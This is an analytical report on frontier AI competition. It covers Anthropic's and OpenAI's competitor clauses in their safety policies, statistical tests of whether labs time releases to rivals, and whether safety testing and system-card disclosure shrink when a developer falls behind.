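Amodei believes Anthropic's strategy has worked overall, despite the revenue and lead it has given up. Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without a mission, so it is unclear whether the mission helped or hurt its position in the race. Its record is consistent with either possibility. Anthropic took first place from OpenAI three times between February 2024 and June 2026, but by September 2026 it had led for only 16% of the time.

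### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, and by its own account the promise did not depend on what other developers did. It then rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, a structure that *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever its rivals do, but it won't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

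For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. If a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team needs to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry make a strong case that such a team couldn't get significant help even by stealing the model, which would probably require much better security than most companies have.

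OpenAI led Epoch's index when Anthropic made this change, which fits the idea that companies loosen their rules when they are behind. But Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models that month, so it may have believed it was ahead.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered that appropriate. In the July version, it also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the rules don't cover. These statements make a pause sound more likely, but they don't oblige Anthropic to do anything when it would rather not pause, which is when a promise would be most useful.

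The rules may change again soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on the speed of AI development, in addition to its rules for particular models.

### The competitor clauses of Anthropic and OpenAI

A competitor clause makes a commitment in a safety framework depend on what rivals do or how far ahead the company is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has had three since February 2026, and their terms were unchanged in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had one since April 2025. The table compares OpenAI's clause with the Anthropic clause that applies when Anthropic is ahead.

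| | Anthropic, when it leads | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards |
| What counts as a lead | A "significant" lead, with no figure in points or months | No lead needed |
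| Consequence | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes its lead is significant | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that capability if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and they remain stronger than the rival's |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy, under the general rules for risk reports | OpenAI's leadership, after advice from an internal safety group |
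| What the company must publish | Regular risk reports, but no separate notice that the clause applies | An acknowledgement of the change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |

Anthropic's clause adds a duty when the company is well ahead, while OpenAI's removes one when a rival is careless. OpenAI could therefore lower its safeguards even while leading, as long as a less careful rival had a sufficiently capable model. In ordinary decisions too, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

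OpenAI's clause is based on the reasoning that a filter prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a cyberattack, and 950 of them would switch to a rival's unprotected model if OpenAI's refused. OpenAI's filter then stops at most 50 attacks. If several developers reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards almost to the level of the one below it, and the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's requirement to stay above its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully protects better, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

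OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin. It had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it assigned that level to GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee decisions about whether a model can move from research to internal use and then to release.

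A model that takes first place falls under Anthropic's clause only if it is "highly capable". Under the policy, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as before and research automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and better methods would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, twice the progress would make it 81 times as effective.

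METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier seems close to this, but Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly to research, which could differ from the pace a year earlier. In July, Anthropic also clarified that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic can therefore have both a lead and heavily automated research without triggering the clause.

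### When Anthropic has to wait

The other two clauses concern careful rivals. If every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must match their overall level of protection and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. The clauses have these results for a highly capable model.

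| Anthropic's position | Competitors' precautions | Must Anthropic delay if its own precautions fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant lead | Strong or weak | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| No significant lead | Strong at every relevant competitor | Yes, until it matches them |
| No significant lead | Weak at one or more relevant competitors | No, but it may choose to |

In a close race, Anthropic no longer has a duty to wait if even one relevant competitor lacks strong precautions, which is more likely when there are more competitors. If each has a 90% chance of strong precautions, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two competitors and 48% with seven. The evidence requirement also favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its competitors' precautions, and both depend on what competitors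 are doing in private.

These rules make Anthropic's behaviour hard to interpret. When Anthropic leads, its rule requires nearly what the leader does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where no team has a mission. If Anthropic delayed one model when it was well ahead and released the next quickly when it was level with its competitors, it would be acting as one expects of a company that responds only to its position in the race. Yet it could be following a rule that it adopted because of its mission.

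To test whether the rule still matters, a researcher could look for a leading developer without one and check whether it also delays a comparable model. If it doesn't, Anthropic's caution depends on both its mission and its position, since Anthropic would have no duty to delay without the rule and no lead to use if it were behind.

### Would a pause by one company make AI safer?

Anthropic defends the change to its pledge by arguing that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

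Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition signed by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The signatories accepted that "intense competitive pressure" left no single developer in a position to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped word the petition.

The argument depends on how a pause affects rivals. Suppose a careful developer's AI systems carry a 2% risk of catastrophe over the next year and a careless rival's carry 6%, for a total of about 8%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than 2 percentage points. That could happen if the rival used the customers it gained to develop faster, or if it had relied on the careful developer's safety research. But if the rival slows down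 too, as it does in the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan, the pause reduces the total risk to less than 6%.

The length of a pause also matters. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and was apparently still one of the top two developers in November. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently slow down for some weeks without an agreement with its rivals. We can learn little from these cases about a year-long pause, after which a company might have neither the best researchers nor much influence on the industry.

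Critics worry that Anthropic could use the competitor clauses to justify going ahead whenever a rival is near. Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe its rivals are close. That belief may also be correct. The leading company has typically held first place on Epoch's index for about 12 weeks, so Anthropic might seldom have to delay for long even if it applied the clauses sincerely.

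*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a hypothetical case in which the clause does apply. Anthropic has a two-month lead and its researchers can't show that its next model is safe, so it has to wait. The delay reduces the company's value by perhaps $2 billion a day, or about $120 billion over the two months, and the company tries the cheapest fixes first. The losses would also tempt the company to conclude after three weeks that its lead was no longer significant.

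Anthropic's policy contains some protection against convenient judgements of this kind. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals pose anyway, its risk report must cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision;
- the benefits of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

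If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission.

Such a report would help researchers by recording where Anthropic thought it stood in the race. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from the published version. The company also has an incentive to describe its rivals as close and careless, because that would justify its decision.

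The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, broadly accepts the case for Anthropic's new policy but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. GovAI also values the new risk reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

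GovAI's point about honesty is convincing if Anthropic would certainly have broken its old promise under pressure. If the outcome was uncertain, the promise still had some value. Breaking it would have embarrassed the company and angered staff who had joined because of it, so executives had a reason to look for an alternative. A company that invokes a competitor clause breaks no promise and avoids most of that embarrassment.

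The fear that weaker commitments will spread is difficult to test so far. OpenAI had a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so it didn't need Anthropic's example. OpenAI rewrote its own policy in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and increased monitoring at the same time.

### What a statistical comparison can show

Suppose a mission adds 10 points to a company's safety score at any position in the race, and leading adds 20 points with or without a mission. A mission may also raise or lower a company's chance of leading. The table shows an invented example of each case.

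| | Mission helps the company lead | Mission holds the company back |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leading without a mission | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of leading with a mission | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct effect of the mission | 10 | 10 |
| Effect through race position | 20 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 6 | 20 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −6 |
| Total effect of the mission | 16 | 4 |

A researcher who compares only companies in the same position gets 10 in both cases. That number measures how much more careful a company with a mission is than an equally placed company without one. It would help a government decide which of two companies level in the race needs closer supervision.

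The totals of 16 and 4, unlike the figure of 10, measure how much more careful a company becomes because its founders gave it a safety mission. A donor or investor deciding whether to support a new safety-minded developer needs the total, because the mission will also affect the company's place in the race. Using 10 would underestimate the benefit in the first case and overestimate it in the second. Neither total includes the company's effect on rivals, which it might push to be more careful or to go faster.

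The total is the simple difference in average scores only if no confounder, such as founders' skill, distorts the comparison.

Comparing companies at the same position can introduce a new error. Suppose a mission adds 10 points to a company's safety score and wealth adds 12, and that half of the developers with a mission and half of those without one are rich. All rich developers lead at the time of grading. Poor developers without a mission never lead, but half of the poor ones with a mission do, because the mission attracts talent. All leaders without a mission are then rich, compared with two thirds of those with one. Wealth therefore adds an average of 12 points to the scores of the first group and 8 to those of the second, so a researcher who compares only leaders would estimate the mission effect at 10 − 4 = 6 points instead of 10. To avoid this error, the researcher would have to compare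 companies with similar resources as well as similar positions.

Competitor clauses cause a deeper difficulty because they can make a mission's direct effect larger for leaders than for followers. Suppose a mission raises the chance of leading from 0.3 to 0.6, and the average scores are as follows.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| With a mission | 80 | 45 |
| Without a mission | 60 | 40 |

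A company without a mission scores 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 on average, and a company with one scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66. The total effect is 20 points, but there are two equally correct ways to divide it:

- If the chance of leading changes first, the average rises from 46 to 52. Position then accounts for 6 points and the mission's direct effect for 14.
- If the direct effect comes first, the average rises from 46 to 55.5. The mission's direct effect then accounts for 9.5 points and position for 10.5.

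The two calculations use the same companies and scores, but position contributes less than half as much as the mission's direct effect in one and slightly more in the other. More data wouldn't settle which calculation is right. A researcher can avoid choosing between them by reporting that a mission adds 20 points for a leader and 5 for a follower, along with how often companies lead with and without a mission.

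## Whether developers time releases to their rivals' launches

The first two views both assume that a rival's launch puts a developer under time pressure. If so, we would expect developers to move their release dates when rivals launch. Those dates are public, unlike most of the work before a release, but a changed date wouldn't show whether the developer also tested less.

Developers have commercial reasons to care about when they release a model. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to many AI models, found that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models*. A model released three weeks after a rival's may therefore miss much of the period in which customers choose. Vercel's customers are software teams that can switch models easily, so other buyers probably switch more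 slowly.

### Which part of a release can move

Training takes months. GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, for example, was 31 August 2025, more than three months before OpenAI released the model. A developer that responds to a rival's launch within days must therefore already have a trained model. It can shorten only the work that follows training: final tests, safeguards, documentation and a gradual rollout.

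Suppose three developers each allow six weeks for this last stage, and a rival launches while they are at different points.

| Developer's stage when the rival launches | Can it release within a week? | What it has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks of training left | No | |
| Two weeks into the last stage | Yes | Three of the four remaining weeks |
| Finished and waiting for a good date | Yes | Nothing |

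Only the second developer cuts any preparation, but outsiders see the second and third developers each launch within a week of the rival. Release dates can therefore show that developers react to each other without showing that anyone became less careful.

A developer can also split the rollout, which lets it launch early and still finish some of its precautions before it opens the riskier kind of access. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 23 April 2026, a week after Anthropic released its latest model. It planned to give software developers direct access once it had finished adding cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

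Prices can change fastest. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below its predecessor's, as reported in FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter. If OpenAI was matching Anthropic, it could have set its prices the night before its launch without changing the model.

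### OpenAI's promise after DeepSeek R1

Sam Altman made the most direct statement that a rival had moved release dates. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Altman praised it on X and added "we will pull up some releases", The Hill reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. The Standard, in *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, took this to mean that OpenAI would release some upcoming products sooner.

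Altman had a reason to write this whether or not OpenAI changed any release dates. Shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% that day (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), and OpenAI needed investors to believe that it would stay ahead.

He named neither the products nor their old dates, which makes the promise hard to check. BGR guessed that he meant o3, a model that OpenAI had already shown to the public. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had already said in December that it was aiming for the end of January. The full o3 followed on 16 April, eleven weeks after the post. That may have been earlier than planned, but we can't tell without knowing OpenAI's schedule as it stood in January.

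OpenAI ranked first on Epoch's index at the time. If Altman did bring releases forward, the leader was reacting to a challenger, which fits better with the view that a close race makes developers rush than with the view that followers are the ones who rush.

A similar sequence occurred in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep trained models in reserve to respond to such launches, but notes that no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models for about four months that year, which shows that reserves of some kind exist, but not that companies time their use to rivals' launches.

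### GPT-5.2 after Gemini 3

The release of GPT-5.2 is the best-documented case, and OpenAI disputes the usual account of it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 12 November | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and takes first place on Epoch's index |
| 1 December | Altman declares a "code red" in a memo to staff |
| First week of December | Press reports give 9 December as the date for GPT-5.2 |
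| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

According to press coverage, the code red led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier than planned. 9to5Mac wrote that the next ChatGPT upgrade would reportedly arrive sooner than expected, and cited a report by The Verge that OpenAI was planning its first response to Gemini 3. The release intervals seem to support this, since GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1.

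Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI executives also said it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3, since the company develops several models at once and had worked on this one for many months.

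The months of work on GPT-5.2 have little bearing on its release date, since any new model takes months. The executives also said that outside customers had been trying it for "several weeks". Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before Altman declared the code red. That seems right, but Gemini 3 came out 13 days before the code red memo. If the customers began three weeks before GPT-5.2's release, they began on 20 November, two days after Gemini 3's.

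According to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, Altman wrote in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI had therefore scheduled the release by 1 December, and Simo could be right that the code red didn't cause it. But Altman could still have moved the date in the two weeks before the memo, for the same reason he later wrote it.

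Only Max Schwarzer, who led the team that handled the last stages of training, addressed that possibility directly. VentureBeat quotes him as saying "this specific week we talked about many months ago". If that is accurate, OpenAI had the week in mind before anyone there had seen Gemini 3. But a company may discuss several weeks before it commits to one, and Schwarzer was speaking at a launch event where OpenAI wanted to dispel talk of panic.

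IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some OpenAI employees wanted to postpone the release to improve the model further. If so, both accounts could be partly true. A rival's launch can affect a release date without bringing it forward, because managers may refuse a two-week delay they would normally allow. OpenAI would then have released the model when it had planned to, and a comparison of planned and actual dates would not show the pressure from Google.

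The 29-day interval is weak evidence too. OpenAI released 14 models in the first 322 days of 2026, an average of one every 23 days, so its pace may have been rising anyway. OpenAI's launch calendar from October 2025 would be much better evidence. Without it, a plausible guess is that OpenAI had already planned a release for around the end of the year and that Gemini 3 made the company less willing to wait.

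The code red delayed some of OpenAI's other projects. Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and AI agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. Comparing release dates only with actual user losses would therefore miss part of the cause, because OpenAI reacted to losses it expected.

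### Launches that fell close together

People who believe that developers time their launches to each other usually point to coincidences. There were many in 2026.

| When | Launches | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the 5th | Same day |
| April | An Anthropic model, then GPT-5.5 on the 23rd | One week |
| July | Kimi K3 on the 16th, then Claude Opus 5 | A few days |
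| Early September | Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st, GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd | Two days |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 on the 22nd, Gemini 4 Argon for selected partners on the 30th | Eight days |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Meta's Muse Ember on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, Qwen4-Max on the 16th, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th | Six launch dates in ten days |

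Google and Meta also released major models in the same early September week as the two flagships, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026). But in late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, so OpenAI does not always answer a rival's launch with its own.

Even the order of launches can be uncertain, as it was in November. TecAdmin dates Gemini 4 Carbon to the day after Fable 5.2, which would make Google the one that followed. But *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on 2 November, said Carbon had taken first place in the world a few days earlier. If so, Anthropic followed Google. Perhaps Google had opened Carbon to a few users first, as it did with Argon.

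The same article reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had already accounted for 19.8% of the usage on one user's bill. If so, OpenAI had a working model at least a week before Fable 5.2 came out. TecAdmin says OpenAI "answered" its rivals on 17 November, but OpenAI could then have chosen only the release date in response to them, since the model already existed. However, the article relies on rumours, and it numbers the next Claude models 5.5, while Anthropic's November models were 5.2.

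A model can have more than one release date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper about open-weight models, recommends that researchers record when each model was announced, when it became available through the developer's own servers, when its weights were published, and when a particular group of users could run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and Anthropic released Opus 5 in between. Whether Anthropic appears to have reacted to Moonshot or launched first therefore depends on which of Kimi K3's dates one uses.

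### How often chance produces a cluster

Suppose a developer picks its release date without looking at its rivals, who launch 20 models a year at random times. They launch an average of 20 × 7/365 = 0.38 models in any seven days. The probability that at least one comes out in the seven days before the developer's release is

1 − e^(−20 × 7/365) ≈ 32%.

So almost a third of this developer's releases would look like quick responses to rivals. Also counting rival launches in the seven days after each release, as lists of clustered releases do, would raise that share to 54%.

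Twenty may be too low for 2026. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models from four companies up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. OpenAI's three rivals released 30 of these, including nine in the last six weeks of that period, or 1.5 a week.

| Rival launches | Chance of at least one in the preceding seven days |
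|---|---|
| 10 a year | 17% |
| 20 a year | 32% |
| 30 in 322 days (three rivals, 2026) | 48% |
| 9 in six weeks (same rivals, October and November) | 78% |

Companies often release two models on the same day, and the newspaper counts both, which inflates the last two figures somewhat. Leaving out Alibaba, Moonshot and other developers has the opposite effect. Either way, a rival would probably have released a model shortly before any OpenAI release in November.

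Even same-day launches can easily happen by chance. With 20 rival launches a year, any one release has about a 5% chance of sharing its date with a rival's. A company that releases 14 models a year on separate days has a 54% chance of at least one shared date. The chance is higher if companies launch only on weekdays, as was the case for every dated launch in the table of clusters.

With a 32% chance per release, four or five of 14 releases would follow a rival's within a week by chance. Eight or more would do so by chance less than 5% of the time, so a count that high can be evidence that a developer times its releases. A researcher would have to choose the seven-day window and the list of rivals before looking at the dates, because someone who tries several windows will eventually find one that gives eight.

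### A better test

The formula assumes that launches are scattered at random, but developers leave time between their own releases, and the whole industry has been speeding up. A better test preserves the spacing between each developer's releases. The researcher measures the time from the last rival launch to each release and averages these gaps. She then repeatedly shifts all of that developer's dates by the same random amount, moving any that run past the end of the record round to the beginning, and recalculates the average each time. If the developer responds to its rivals, the actual average gap should be shorter than nearly all the shifted ones.

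The test needs many releases because a few can appear to follow rivals' launches by chance. Suppose that over twelve weeks, rivals launch in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and a developer releases models in weeks 2, 6 and 11, each exactly one week after a rival. If we shift the developer's calendar by four weeks, wrapping from week 12 back to week 1, its releases fall in weeks 6, 10 and 3. The gaps are then 1, 0 and 2 weeks, again an average of one. Of the twelve possible positions, including the original, four have an average gap of one week or less, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong a third of the time.

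Shifting by whole weeks keeps releases on their usual weekdays. One year of data then gives 52 positions, so even a perfect result would arise by chance 1 time in 52, or about 2% of the time.

Long shifts can mislead when releases are becoming more frequent. Of the 44 models released by 18 November, 12 came in the last six weeks, which is 27% of the models in 13% of the time. If the test moved OpenAI's November releases to March, their gaps would grow because rivals launched less often in spring, and OpenAI would look responsive even if it wasn't. Limiting the shift to four weeks in either direction avoids most of this problem, but it leaves only nine positions, so the lowest possible p-value is 11%. A convincing answer would require combining data from several developers or several years.

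A test that looks only for releases soon after a rival's launch would miss two other ways a developer may time its own. Launch plans leak, as they did before GPT-5.2 and apparently before GPT-6.2, so a developer that hears of a rival's date may try to release first. It may also wait until the rival's news has died down.

### Common causes

Two developers can launch in the same week because both are responding to the same outside event, such as a conference. New hardware can have the same effect, since companies that receive the same new chips in the same quarter may finish training at about the same time. Shifting the calendars doesn't solve this problem, because it separates launches that a shared event brought together as well as launches timed to a rival's.

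The Super Bowl probably explains why Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models on Thursday, 5 February 2026. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reports that both companies were about to run advertisements during the game that Sunday and that their executives had been trading insults all week. A company that has bought an expensive television slot has good reason to launch its new model just before it, so each could have chosen that Thursday without knowing the other's plans.

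Holidays can also cause releases to cluster. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year of 2026, when people in China spend a lot of time online. They included Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The paper calls the holiday a Schelling point, meaning a date that competitors settle on without talking to each other. It offers no statistical test, and it says Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex followed this wave, although both came out eleven days before Qwen 3.5. Chinese developers may well aim for the holiday, but they would do so for the audience even if they had no rivals.

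One way to deal with such causes is to leave out launches within a week or two of major conferences, holidays and chip deliveries. Another is to check which company launches second. A shared event should make OpenAI launch just after Google about as often as the reverse. If OpenAI came second in nine cases out of twelve, that would be weak evidence that it was responding to Google. If neither company tended to follow the other, OpenAI would still come second at least nine times out of twelve about 7% of the time.

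No published study appears to have tested whether AI developers time releases to their rivals' launches. The nearest is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which compiles 29 release dates from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 from other developers. It uses them to measure how share prices move around a launch and doesn't test whether one launch affects another. Its calendar could be a starting point, but the 29 dates average fewer than six per company. The dates also come from different kinds of source, including a research paper for one model and Amazon's product documentation for DeepSeek R1, and an error of a few days could reverse the order of two launches in the same week.

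Anthropic's decision at the end of November 2026 to pause the general release of new advanced models provides another test. If OpenAI and Google had been timing their releases to Anthropic's, they should take longer between releases during the pause. If they keep to their usual intervals, Anthropic's launches probably affected their timing less than the clusters suggest.

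## Whether testing and disclosure shrink when a developer falls behind

How long a developer tested a model, what the tests found and when it published the results are better evidence of its care than its release dates. If developers take less care when they fall behind, the same company should test and publish less when it is behind than when it is ahead.

The table classifies twelve releases, one of them cancelled, by the developer's position just before the release date, because a strong model can change the ranking on the day it comes out. From GPT-4o onwards, positions on model capability follow Epoch's index. A system card counts as late if it appeared after the public could use the model.

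| Release | Position just before | Testing | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, early 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Staff warned that it wasn't ready | Short overview only |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Ahead, after ChatGPT's success | About six months of safety work | On release day |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | First for five weeks | Final tests squeezed into about a week | 87 days late |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Length unknown | About three weeks late |
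| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Behind Google | Length unknown | None |
| o3, April 2025 | Behind Google for about two weeks | Under a week for some testers | On release day |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Some tests, results unpublished at launch | Six weeks late |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Behind OpenAI | Included outside testers | On release day |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Behind Google for three weeks | Some staff wanted more time | On release day |
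| Muse agent, September 2026 | Far behind in models, and chasing a start-up in agents | Months of extra work, then launch with known faults | Not a new model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | First, or level with Anthropic | Worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Release cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Roughly level with Anthropic | Mixed results on honesty | On release day |

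Three of the six model releases by followers from 2024 onwards had a system card on release day, as did one of the two by leaders, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Eight releases are too few to establish that position makes no difference, but they don't show the large gap one would expect if followers routinely hid their results.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's behaviour changed quickly once it fell behind. It presented LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted a public release and left to found a start-up when executives refused. Even after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's managers told staff that wrong answers would damage its reputation more than a small company's.

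Weeks later, in January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the first users on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April that Bard had given dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving to employees who tried it before its release, and that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled her own team's risk assessment. She replied that senior leaders had decided together to approve a limited experiment with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

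Google's mission was the same in February as in November, so its new position is a good explanation for the change, though not the only one. ChatGPT had also shown that the public would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, which would have lowered Google's estimate of the risk to its reputation even without a race. Google may have held LaMDA back to protect its income rather than the public. It earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that gave direct answers threatened that income. In Cabral's models, a leader similarly plays safe because it has a lot to lose.

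Google was still behind when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. The model took first place on Epoch's index, but Google published no model card for about three weeks. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Anyone could already use the model, so "experimental" was a better description of Google's plans than of the public's access. Google had used the same reasoning for Bard two years earlier.

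Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published its model card the same day, along with a report on the dangerous capabilities covered by its safety framework. Google said the model had gone through more safety evaluations than any of its earlier models, and that outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had taken part. By then OpenAI had held first place for seven months. Google's position was therefore the same before both Gemini releases, or slightly worse before the second, yet its disclosure improved.

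Outside pressure probably accounts for some of that improvement. In August 2025, dozens of British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a public promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect the same month, and in September California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model from January 2026. The law also makes system cards less useful for testing any of the four views, because publishing a card on time is no longer evidence of a comfortable position in the race or a sincere mission if every large developer has to do it.

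### OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it then spent six months making the model safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, although Microsoft had already been using the model in its Bing search engine for five weeks.

Fourteen months later OpenAI was first on Epoch's index again, but it was in much more of a hurry. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew the results. The company said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said a week was enough time to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI published the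 system card on 8 August, almost three months after it released the model.

GPT-4o counts against the view that leaders are careful, because OpenAI had been the leader for 34 days when it launched the model. OpenAI may have felt threatened, since Anthropic had held first place for 40 days that spring and Google's annual conference was due to start the day after the launch. If it hurried for that reason, the launch fits the close-race view rather than the claim that being first makes the difference.

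The most quoted figures on testing time concern o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* summarises a Financial Times report that drew on interviews with eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some of those working on o3 had less than a week, and one of them called the pace reckless. METR, which tested o3 and a smaller model for OpenAI, wrote that it had only three weeks and that a longer study would probably have revealed more.

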